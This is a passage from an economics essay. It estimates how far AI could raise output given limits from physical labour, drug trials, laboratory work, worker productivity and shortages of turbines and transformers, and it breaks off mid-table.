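Studies of machines and workers, by contrast, suggest an elasticity below 1. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues gathered 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they allowed for publication bias and two weaknesses in method. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young of 0.4 to 0.5. This proxy is also flawed, because most of the capital in these studies is buildings and machines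 that help workers, whereas AI does the work itself. The two proxies give elasticities on opposite sides of 1, so we can't settle the question with either alone.

Barnett bases his pessimistic case on a third source, the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods, which economists often set at about 0.5. The two are poor substitutes because a starving person has little use for a refrigerator. Barnett treats this figure as a lower bound for the elasticity between remote and physical work. The critic traced it to a study of inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed values between 0.34 and 0.6 without much evidence. The figure also describes what people buy, while we need an elasticity that describes how an economy produces things. We therefore have no good reason to rule out a σ below 0.5. If half of displaced workers move, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.34 reduces the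 ceiling from about 1.9 times today's output to about 1.6 times.

Barnett combines these values with a remote workforce that grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That would take tens of billions of digital workers, and he estimates that even ten billion would need the equivalent of roughly 250 million H100s, a chip widely used for AI. At σ = 0.5, American GDP roughly doubles, and at σ = 10, it rises more than tenfold. Barnett thinks a tenfold rise is probable and does not rule out a hundredfold one. At σ = 10, his formula gives well over a tenfold rise, with output reaching about 31 times today's level if remote work increases a hundredfold and about 300 times if it increases a thousandfold.

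Once σ is comfortably above 1, its exact value matters much less than these sources might suggest. A thousandfold increase in remote work multiplies output by about 70 if σ is 1.5 and by about 240 if σ is 4. It matters more whether σ is above or below 1, and whether it stays there as AI grows.

### The accountants and the bricklayers

The critic mainly objects to the second part of that question. An elasticity describes how an economy responds to a small change from where it is now. Barnett's formula applies the same number even after remote work has grown a thousandfold.

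To show how it might fail, the critic imagines an economy with two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers, that both use some remote and some in-person work. When remote work gets cheaper, each firm can use more of it in place of in-person work, and customers can buy more accounting and less bricklaying. The overall elasticity is a weighted average of these two responses, and the weights shift as remote work becomes more plentiful.

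In one version, remote work makes up 75 per cent of the accounting firm's inputs and 25 per cent of the bricklaying firm's. The firms can barely change their mix of inputs, with an elasticity of 0.01, but customers switch readily between the two products, with an elasticity of 44. The overall elasticity is a weighted average of these two. At the start, customers' switching has a weight of about 23 per cent, so the overall elasticity is about 0.23 × 44, or 10. An economist measuring this economy would find the value that Barnett uses in his optimistic case.

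Now remote work becomes almost free. The price of accounting falls faster than the price of bricklaying, so customers switch to accounting. Once they buy almost nothing else, the only adjustment left is for accounting firms to change their mix of remote and in-person work, which they can hardly do. The overall elasticity therefore falls below 1 and approaches 0.01. Each unit of accounting still needs a quarter of a unit of in-person work, and the example's values imply that in-person work is 58 per cent of all inputs at the start. Even if every bricklayer went to work for the accounting firms, output could reach only 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3 times its initial level.

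The critic gives the initial share of remote work as 34 per cent, to match Barnett, but the critic's values imply 42 per cent. If the example is adjusted to start at 34 per cent, output stalls at about 2.6 times its initial level instead, so the argument still holds.

An elasticity of 44 between accounts and walls is absurd, but the critic calls the model highly stylised and uses it to show what could happen, not to forecast. In another version, the accounting firm's inputs are 99 per cent remote and customers' elasticity is 10. Output then rises about 50-fold before the bottleneck appears, although the firms are just as rigid as before. The difference comes from how much in-person work is still needed for the most digital product that people can switch to. Output can rise a long way if people will accept products that need almost no physical work in place of houses and hospital care, but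 not if even the most digital products still need a quarter of their inputs in person.

The critic takes more realistic numbers from research on production networks, which traces how industries buy from one another. A widely used set of values from the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi puts the elasticity at 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, 0.5 between the goods a firm buys in and its own labour and capital, and 0.001 between the different goods it buys in. At 0.001, if the price of steel doubled relative to the price of rubber, a carmaker would change the ratio in which it uses them by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Because all three numbers are below 1, other inputs can't easily make up for a shortage of physical work. But Baqaee and Farhi chose these values to study business cycles, during which a carmaker has little time to design a different car.

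### How much firms can change over several years

Optimists argue that, given more time, firms would redesign what they make. Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks needed for production. A builder facing a shortage of electricians might, for example, have AI design a house whose wiring arrives installed in factory-made panels. The house would need less skilled work on site, so over a few years σ would look higher.

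Jones and Tonetti treat redesign as a better way to perform an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, but they have moved from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor. Each change raises productivity in that task, while every task remains essential. They also note that once firms can automate more tasks, the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks. Evidence from a period when firms could not reorganise may therefore understate how far machines can replace people in the long run.

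The best evidence on how much time matters comes from Indian factories. In 1991 India suddenly cut its import tariffs by different amounts for different products, which made some materials much cheaper relative to others. In *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, Peter and Ruane (2022) compared what factories bought in 1989 and 1996 and found an elasticity of 3.1 between broad types of material, such as metals and plastics, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 to 4.4. Earlier American studies, which followed firms for a year or less after a temporary shock, had found values close to 0. The latest version of the paper, *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026), again finds high elasticities in the long run and much lower ones over shorter periods.

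This strongly supports the idea that time makes substitution easier, but the effect has limits. In the same study, the elasticity between energy, materials and services was only 0.4, even though the factories had up to seven years to adjust. The elasticity between the goods and services a factory bought and its own workers and machines was 0.6. If metal becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to plastic, an elasticity of 3.1 implies that a factory will raise its ratio of metal to plastic by about 39 per cent. If services become 10 per cent cheaper relative to materials, an elasticity of 0.4 implies that it will raise its ratio of services to materials by about 4 per cent.

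Cognitive and physical work seem more like services and materials than like metal and plastic. A factory can make a bucket from plastic instead of metal, but it can't replace either material with legal advice. So the Indian evidence as a whole favours a value below 1 for at least the first decade. However, that evidence comes from individual factories, and an economy can also adjust when customers change what they buy or new firms replace old ones. Indian factories in 1996 also couldn't use AI to redesign their production lines.

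There is still little evidence from AI itself. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an elasticity between tasks of 1.17, but with a standard error of 1.64. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to 4.4, which includes nearly every proposed value except those based on the pandemic. Almost all the information behind the estimate comes from one statistic, the fall in the extra pay that education brings.

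The elasticity between labour and AI may not be a single number. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Scale* that firms pay a fixed cost to train or fine-tune an AI system before it does any work. A factory that inspects a million parts a year can spread the cost of a camera system over far more parts than a workshop that inspects a thousand, so the workshop may keep its human inspector even though the technology is the same. In their model, the elasticity is therefore an outcome that changes with the scale of production, so a forecaster can't simply look it up.

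Most models of advanced AI just assume a value. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) sets the elasticity between cognitive and physical work at 1 and gives them equal weight in a numerical example. With physical work fixed, a thousandfold increase in cognitive work would then raise output about 32 times. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI and growth, users choose how strongly tasks complement one another, and the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. Kording and Marinescu's 0.6 comes from American manufacturing. Differences between such models' ceilings often come from the values people chose.

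### Ranges to use

For the first two or three years, values of σ between 0.2 and 0.5 fit the evidence best. This range covers most estimates for capital and labour, as well as the value Jones appears to use. Studies of firms facing sudden shocks suggest that σ might be even lower. Over about a decade, the Indian results for broad categories of input suggest 0.4 to 0.6. There is little evidence for longer periods, but a range of 0.6 to 1 allows for redesign and for customers changing what they buy. A value above 1 is possible, but the main evidence for it comes from studies of skilled workers, who have bodies and can take physical jobs.

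| Time since AI took over cognitive work | α | σ | Displaced workers who move into physical work | Output as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three years | 0.22–0.30 (share of GDP) | 0.2–0.5 | None | 1.06–1.4 |
| About ten years | 0.34–0.46 (share of wages) | 0.4–0.6 | Half | 1.7–3.5 |
| Several decades | 0.34–0.46 (share of wages) | 0.6–1 | All | 2.8–33 |

*Output after a thousandfold rise in cognitive work, with no new robots and no gain from new ideas. The lower figure in each row combines the lower values of α and σ, and the higher figure combines the higher values. The second and third rows assume that buildings and machines increase in step with the work that people and AI do.*

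The first row is deliberately strict, since even the teacher can't swap marking for classroom hours. In the last row, most of the spread comes from σ. With α at 0.34, raising σ from 0.6 to 1 increases output from 2.8 to 14 times today's level, whereas raising α to 0.46 with σ at 0.6 increases it to only about 4.6 times.

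## Getting from a scientific answer to a working product

The estimates so far leave out the gains from new ideas. An idea adds nothing to output until people have turned it into a product and put it to use. Superintelligence might cut the time some of these steps take to almost nothing, but how much that helps depends on how long the other steps take.

### The steps from idea to use

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes hands, equipment or elapsed time |
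|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Reading earlier work, finding patterns in data, choosing what to test | New measurements, where existing data can't settle the question |
| Experiment | Design and analysis | Making samples, running instruments, waiting for cells to grow |
| Prototype | Drawings, control software, choice of parts | Machining, assembly, delivery of parts |
| Test | Simulation, deciding which tests are worth running | Test ranges, patients, months of wear or treatment |
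| Approval | Writing the application and much of the reviewing | Officials' consent and any further tests they ask for |
| Manufacture | Factory layout, scheduling, training | Tooling, materials, machines, workers |
| Installation | Planning and instructions for crews | Crews on site, access to buildings, connection to power or water |

Products usually go through these steps more than once because engineers have to revise the design when a test fails. This is why Fukuyama emphasizes trial and error so heavily.

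In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the US Navy officer Sean Lavelle describes a similar chain for weapons. Troops notice a problem in battle, researchers establish the science behind a possible solution, engineers build prototypes, testers try them, and factories produce the version that works. Lavelle argues that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step. He argues that AGI would make it plentiful, and that the scarce inputs would then be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that carry data back from the battlefield.

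Lavelle's historical example is the P-51 Mustang, an American Second World War fighter. Pilots reported that its range and altitude were poor, so engineers fitted a Merlin engine, which greatly improved the aircraft. A better engineer might have predicted the altitude problem from the first engine's specifications, so the example doesn't prove that the pilots' reports were necessary. His argument is stronger for enemy tactics, which designers can't work out in advance because the enemy keeps changing them.

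Lavelle wants the United States to build adaptable factories before AGI arrives and keep them busy with steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons. He also wants it to build drones now, even though the software that flies them is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. The drone proposal shows a gap in the case for a tight limit, because an army that already owns 100,000 drones could load better software onto all of them in a day without involving a factory. Lavelle doesn't say how long any step would take. He suggests that military innovation could speed up from decades to weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the slow factories he describes unless most of the innovation is in software.

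### A drug with discovery time set to zero

Medicine has better figures, because firms and regulators record when each trial starts. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an estimate by Paul and colleagues that separates discovery from preclinical testing, the laboratory and animal work done before any human trial. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), a team largely from the US health department, used data from 2000 to 2018 in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* and treated everything before the first human trial as one stage. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, Phase II whether it seems to work, and Phase III whether it works in a larger group.

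| Stage | Paul and colleagues | Sertkaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 54 | – |
| Preclinical testing | 12 | 31.2 (whole stage before human trials) |
| Phase I | 18 | 16.6 |
| Phase II | 30 | 27.2 |
| Phase III | 30 | 25.9 |
| Review | 18 | 16.2 |
| **Total** | **162** | **117.1** |
| **Total with the discovery stage at zero** | **108** | **85.9** |

*Figures in months. Sertkaya and colleagues count from the start of one stage to the start of the next, because stages overlap. Their last row sets the whole stage before human trials to zero.*

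On the first set of figures, instant discovery cuts the total from 13.5 years to 9, or by a third. On the second, it cuts the total from 9.8 years to 7.2, or by 27 per cent, but this overstates the effect of instant discovery because the calculation also removes the animal tests.

If discovery takes a share d of the total time needed to reach a working product, and AI does it C times as fast, the whole process runs 1/[d/C + (1 − d)] times as fast. If d is one third, even infinitely fast discovery makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. The arithmetic is the same as for the ceiling on output when σ is 0.5.

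AI has already delivered much of this gain. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to discover rentosertib, its drug for lung scarring, compared with a typical four to five years. Cutting discovery from 54 months to 18 reduces the first total to 126 months, and superintelligence could save at most another year and a half on discovery. The company's own timetable is close to 126 months. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that it identified the drug's target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, about 129 months later. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that once a firm has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

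The company expects to take 26 months to enrol the 320 patients in its Phase III trial, and the last of them then needs 12 months of treatment. It allows another month for first results, three months to file for approval and six months for the review. AI could do the analysis and the filing in days, and twice as many hospitals might enrol the patients in half the time. The 12 months of treatment would remain unless doctors could rely on an earlier sign that the drug works. Such a sign may exist. Insilico Medicine reports that in its Phase IIa trial, patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while patients on placebo lost 20. But that trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and it mainly tested safety.

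Human trials have recently become slower, despite better AI. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts clinical development at 10 years in total in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before. Enrolment took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Firms spend part of these gaps making decisions and planning the next trial, which is cognitive work, so not all the time after discovery is spent on physical work.

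Regulators can also change the timetable. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which American regulators can grant on early evidence of benefit, complete clinical development about three years sooner. If discovery took no time and every drug saved those three years, the first total would fall to 72 months, less than half its present length. Not every drug could save that time, because many diseases lack a reliable early sign of benefit. AI might find more such signs, but researchers would have to follow patients for years to confirm that the signs predict the outcome.

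### What a higher success rate would change

Most drug candidates that enter human trials fail. In the data that Sertkaya and colleagues used, 60.2 per cent of candidates that enter Phase I go on to Phase II, 35.9 per cent of those reach Phase III, 65.5 per cent of those reach regulatory review, and regulators approve 88.3 per cent of what they review. Overall, 12.5 per cent of candidates that enter Phase I are approved, so firms have to start human trials of eight candidates, on average, to get one approved drug.

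AI might choose better drug candidates. The same study gives the average number of patients per trial (51, 235 and 630 in phases 1, 2 and 3) and the number of trials per drug in each phase (two, two and three), so we can calculate how many patients each approval needs.

| Assumption | Approvals per 100 candidates entering trials | Trial patients per approval |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates from 2000–2018 | 12.5 | 6,300 |
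| Phase I success rises to 75 per cent | 15.6 | 6,200 |
| Phase II success doubles to 71.8 per cent | 25.0 | 4,800 |
| Every trial succeeds | 88.3 | 2,800 |

*Failed candidates complete all the trials in the phase where they fail. The last row keeps the 88.3 per cent approval rate.*

If the number of patients who join trials each year stayed the same, choosing drug candidates perfectly would raise approvals to about 2.3 times their present rate. That estimate assumes trials stay at their present size, but better drugs could be tested in smaller ones. Other things being equal, a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect the effect.

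A higher success rate can greatly shorten the wait for a treatment, even though each successful drug takes just as long to develop. Suppose researchers working on one disease test one candidate at a time, starting on a new one after each failure. At the rates above, they would wait an average of 27 years from the first human test to an approval. If Phase II success doubled, the average wait would fall to 16 years.

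So far AI seems to have improved drugs' success rate in Phase I trials, where it matters least, but not in Phase II. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase I success rate of 75 per cent for AI-enabled drugs from small firms, well above that of comparable drugs without AI, but no difference in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports a similar pattern from an analysis of about sixty AI-discovered molecules, with 80 to 90 per cent succeeding in Phase I and about 40 per cent in Phase II. Its explanation is that Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, which AI designs well, while Phase II depends on whether the chosen target drives the disease, where AI has not yet helped.

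Even the Phase I result may overstate AI's advantage. In *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. When the biology is uncertain, AI-identified drugs fail as other drugs do. For example, Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that one such drug, developed by Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial. Superintelligence might be far better at choosing targets, in which case the time saved in discovery would be a minor part of its contribution to medicine.

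### Protein designs and mathematical proofs

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published the results of asking GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, to design proteins that attach to five targets, including some involved in cancer and immune disease. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. A specialised model then proposed the sequence of chemical building blocks for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. Onava, OpenAI's laboratory partner, tested 322 designs. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of these, or 10.9 per cent, attached to their targets. More than half of these successes were for one target, and another target had only one.

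Results varied just as much when the model proposed new sequences for known small proteins. For one target, 75 of 88 designs attached, but for another only 8 of 59 did. The model could easily produce candidates for both, but laboratory tests were needed to find out which ones worked. In an account of earlier work with the biotechnology firm Retro Biosciences, OpenAI said that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

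Attachment is also only the first requirement for a drug, because a protein can attach to its target without changing the target's behaviour. According to Kasanmascheff's *GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, researchers would still have to find out whether the proteins avoid other molecules, stay stable and have the intended biological effect. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* notes that some scientists suspect such models partly reproduce designs from their training data. That matters for judging how well the model understands proteins, but a reproduced design would need the same laboratory tests as an original one.

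Mathematics has no laboratory stage. Because a computer can check each proof, an AI can make a million wrong attempts and lose only computing time. Rapid progress in mathematics, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is therefore much weaker evidence of how fast medicine or engineering will advance.

### Fewer, more parallel and more automated experiments

Better theory reduces the number of ideas that need testing. At a success rate of 10.9 per cent, a laboratory must make about 26 proteins to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that attaches. If better design raised the rate to 50 per cent, five would be enough. Insilico Medicine says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme and takes 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. The comparison is the company's own, but it fits the independent account of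 rentosertib well enough to make a large saving credible.

Experiments can also run in parallel. If researchers put 20 candidates for a disease into trials at once, each with a 12.5 per cent chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 93 per cent, and they would know in about seven years instead of decades. This would require about twenty times as many places in early trials, and the 93 per cent figure assumes that the candidates fail independently. If all 20 act on the same target and that target is wrong, they will all fail. Parallel trials are therefore most useful when the candidates work in different ways, and AI could probably supply such candidates. Running trials in parallel doesn't help with experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones.

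Automated laboratories address the shortage of workers by using robots to handle samples and instruments. Insilico Medicine and its collaborators used one to test whether blocking rentosertib's target reduces signs of ageing in cells, and report that it did. A robot that works day and night is available for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a technician. It could therefore get through a queue of short chemical tests about four times as fast, but a cell culture that takes a week to grow would still take a week.

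The robots' work ends before clinical trials, the slowest part of drug development, begin. Proffitt calls Insilico's rentosertib trial "surprisingly traditional" for a company with its own robotic laboratories. An Insilico vice-president predicted that the trial would need about 50 hospitals or clinics, where staff have to find patients and follow them for a year. In Paul and colleagues' figures, preclinical testing takes 12 months, so halving it would shorten the whole process by less than 4 per cent. Automated laboratories could help more by testing many more hypotheses about disease before a trial starts, which might raise Phase II success. Faster laboratory work should also save a larger share of the total time in fields where products don't need human trials, such as new materials.

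### Whether ideas limit growth at all

The calculation assumes that more discoveries would lead to more growth once they got through the chain. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* questions this. In Paul Romer's standard 1990 model, growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by each one's productivity. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. Bloom, Jones and colleagues concluded that each researcher must be achieving less. For example, it takes 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. On that view, adding millions of artificial researchers is the right remedy.

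Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues studied more than four decades of data on American firms and reached a different conclusion. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and that those ideas help firms grow about as much as before. They attribute slower growth to trends that affect all firms, whatever their ideas. The Economic Innovation Group suggests three possible causes: ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to others, the labour supply grows more slowly, and large firms use political influence to hold back competitors.

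This is good evidence against assuming that many more ideas would automatically produce a boom, but it doesn't show that ideas no longer matter. If an idea still adds as much to a firm's growth as it did in 1980, then ten times as many ideas could add a great deal, even while other trends pull growth down. But part of a firm's growth comes from taking customers from its rivals, which adds little to the economy as a whole. Of the three suggested causes, only slower growth in the labour supply involves a shortage of workers. The other two would also hold back an economy with plenty of robots.

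### Human checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu (2026) argue that the scarce input will be people's capacity to check what AI has done and take responsibility for it. In their account, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and data grow, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds.

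Suppose a firm spends 95 hours designing a bridge and 5 hours checking the design. If AI does all the designing, the same staff can complete at most 20 times as many designs while people still do all the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. They warn against using AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots.

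The limit holds only if firms insist on checking. In the model, a firm may profit from releasing unchecked work while other people bear the risk, so measured output can grow quickly even when much of it is faulty. Catalini and colleagues offer this as theory and don't estimate how much checking each industry needs.

Mathematics is the clearest exception, because people can have a small, trusted program check a long proof. They still have to confirm that the program checked the theorem they meant to prove, but that takes far less time than reading the whole proof. Drug trials also fit the theory badly, because patients have to take the drug for a year before there are any results. An expert can then read the results in a few days, so AI could save at most a few days by reading them faster.

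## Getting more from the workers, machines and materials that exist

The ceilings calculated so far include only the growth in physical work that comes from displaced workers moving into it. But each worker could also get more done. If crews and machines did twice as much in a day, the ceiling would double, even if no one had built a capable robot yet. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could raise physical output about tenfold in this way.

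### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar describe AI-directed human labour, in which manual workers carry phones or wear sensors with cameras and microphones. An AI watches the work and gives each person specific advice in real time. It also looks for wasted steps across the whole factory, and when one crew on a large project falls behind, it changes the other crews' plans. None of this needs better robots, so it could start soon after AI becomes capable enough, if workers and regulators accept it. Davidson and Hadshar note that workers might lose some of their freedom. They call their work a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of the gains.

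| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | A more cautious estimate | Assumption behind the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | 1.2–1.3 | The average worker improves by one standard deviation |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | 1.3–1.9 | The average firm improves by one standard deviation |
| More manual workers | about 2 | 1.3–1.4 | Half of displaced cognitive workers move |
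| **All three together** | about 10 | 2.0–3.5 | |

*Each figure is a multiple of today's level. The three factors multiply, and Davidson and Hadshar round 12 down to 10.*

The first factor rests on studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. A worker one standard deviation above the mean outperforms about five colleagues in six and, in one study, produces 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 740, produces 1.6 times the average in that study and 1.9 times in another. To reach a factor of 2, the typical worker would therefore have to become slightly better than the best of several hundred. Davidson and Hadshar also cite the range of American labourers' pay, $13 to $26 an hour, but pay differs between towns for reasons unrelated to skill.

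Instructions can give workers knowledge faster than they can give them manual skill. In 2017 executives at General Electric and Upskill, a software firm, reported that a technician wiring a wind turbine's control box performed 34 per cent better the first time the instructions were displayed in front of the technician's eyes. This was a single demonstration by companies with an interest in the result, but it involved the kind of labour that is now scarce. The gain is closer to the cautious figure than to a doubling.

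For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Part of that gap comes from better equipment, which AI can't supply quickly, so they use two standard deviations instead of three. Good firms also tend to hire good workers, so the first two factors probably overlap.

An experiment gives a better idea of what advice alone can do. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) arranged five months of free management consulting for randomly chosen textile plants in India, many of which had poor stock control and no routine maintenance. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Superintelligence would presumably give better advice than the consultants, and it would continue beyond five months. Even so, 17 per cent is far below a threefold gain, and these plants had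 more room for improvement than most American ones.

The third factor is labour reallocation, which the earlier ceilings already include. Even if every displaced worker took up physical work, the amount of physical work done would grow by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.9. To avoid counting these people twice, we should multiply the earlier results only by the first two factors, which together come to 1.6 to 2.5 on the cautious figures. The ten-year range of 1.7 to 3.5 times today's output then becomes roughly 2.6 to 8.6 times, if buildings, machines and materials keep pace.

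### How long it takes to train an electrician

An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years and combines paid work with classes. An accountant who loses her job to AI in 2027 and starts an electrical apprenticeship straight away would qualify in about 2031. A welder can learn to make simple, repeated joints in a factory within months, though pipe and structural welding take much longer.

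Apprentice electricians are useful long before they finish training, since they pull cable and mount boxes from the first weeks. The scarce workers are those who can work unsupervised and sign off the result. AI could let one licensed electrician oversee more novices by monitoring a camera on each novice's helmet and flagging wrong connections before anyone switches on the power. Many American states limit the number of apprentices per licensed electrician, so legislators would have to agree to raise those limits. If they did, training time would limit the number of supervisors more than the total number of workers.

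### Running the same machines for longer

A bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks, and ten new machinists are little use to a workshop with one lathe. Suppose workers receive 65 per cent of the income from physical production, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 0.5. If people get twice as much work done with the same machines, output rises to 1.5 times today's level. If they get 3.5 times as much done, it rises to 1.9 times, and the full tenfold gain raises it to only 2.4 times.

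But firms leave many machines idle for most of the week. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a study of how fast an automated economy could grow, points out that a factory may run one shift a day, five days a week. The study takes 40 of the 168 hours in a week as typical for construction. Displaced office workers could staff a second shift. If machines ran twice as many hours, the same three increases in labour would multiply output by 2.0, 2.8 and 4.2. Extra shifts would help much less in electricity, where the study assumes plants already run about 140 hours a week.

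### What American data centres are waiting for

Data-centre owners have plenty of money and are in a hurry, so their delays are a good guide to which inputs money can't buy quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, built a financial model of the industry and found that the time it takes to get power matters more to a project than energy costs or tax incentives.

Building data centres takes large crews for a short time. Salon (2026) reports that about 1,500 people are building one Texas data centre that will employ about 100 once finished. At a Louisiana site owned by Meta, 5,000 builders will be replaced by 500 permanent staff. According to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*, a 250,000-square-foot centre can now require about 1,500 skilled tradespeople. Crews can move to another site when they finish, so the shortage of workers limits how many centres the country can build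 each year, not how many it can eventually have. If AI direction made these crews 30 per cent more productive, about 1,150 people could do the work of 1,500.

PwC, a consultancy that advises construction projects, says that even those with permits, finance and a grid connection are finding a lack of workers to be their final obstacle. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission construction, also warns of funded projects with nobody to build them. Pay has risen where competition for workers is fiercest. In Abilene, the data centre paid electricians 75 per cent more than one local contractor could afford, though average pay for electricians nationwide has not risen by that much. A premium of that size should attract recruits, but those who began an apprenticeship in 2026 will not qualify until 2030 or 2031, so for several years higher pay will mostly move electricians from one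 employer to another.

Demand for power is also very large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping* cites a McKinsey projection that new American data centres will need more than 600 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030. Spread over a year, that averages about 68 gigawatts. Buyers worldwide ordered only about 100 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025, up 72 per cent from 2024, according to the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) gives that count and the findings of a workshop report from Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory. Buyers of some large turbines now wait more than five years, and the average price rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months.

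Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating power on site. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that this helps with permits and grid connections but not with equipment, because on-site systems need many of the same components. In RAND's scenarios, which are illustrations rather than forecasts, disruptions to the supply of key components reduce the net capacity available from the grid in 2030 by 7 to 31 per cent.

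### Queues for transformers and machine tools

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and every large power station or data centre needs at least one. The US government's infrastructure advisory council (NIAC) reported in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) that buyers had to wait two to four years, compared with a few months in 2020. In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, the average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. By May 2026, buyers were waiting up to four years for high-capacity units, according to analysts quoted in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

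Buyers could get a transformer within months in 2020, so most of the extra time in a four-year wait is spent in a queue. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 on order, a new customer waits three years. If the factory doubles its output, the wait falls to a year and a half, even though each transformer takes just as long to make.

Manufacturers have expanded, though not by enough to meet demand. Power Magazine reports that demand for substation transformers rose 116 per cent after 2019, and that supply of power transformers fell 30 per cent short of demand in 2025. If supply matched demand in 2019 and the shortfall applies equally to substation units, manufacturers supplied about one and a half times as many substation transformers in 2025 as in 2019, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. Gas turbines may follow a similar course. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects waits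 to start falling by 2027 as new factories open, but participants in Oak Ridge's workshop expected shortages of skilled workers in precision casting, coatings and repair to last longer.

Waits for other factory equipment are much shorter. ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 53.3%* (2026), a monthly survey by an association of purchasing managers, found that American manufacturers committed to capital purchases an average of 171 days ahead in June 2026, with about 27 per cent committing a year or more ahead. The average covers everything from machine tools to forklifts, and it barely changed between March and July. But in September one machinery maker said its orders and delivery times had both doubled, according to MHL News' *Supplier Delivery Index from ISM Continues Decline*.

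These waits could become much longer if superintelligence set off a rush to build factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* argues that the American economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, to switch to rapid growth immediately. Machine tools are a particular problem because manufacturers need them to make more machine tools.

Construction can go much faster than it usually does. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, citing TIME magazine, reports that construction costs about twice as much in America as in Asia and that projects can take twice as long. Much of the American delay therefore comes from rules, planning and organisation, and better management or politics could reduce it without extra workers. The power supply takes longer to build.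 In Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom*, Hitachi Energy's chief executive says a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the generation and transmission behind it can take around a decade.

| Input | What intelligence can do | What money can do | What labour can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and transformers | Reduce rejected parts, simplify designs | **Build more factories** | Staff extra shifts, once trained |
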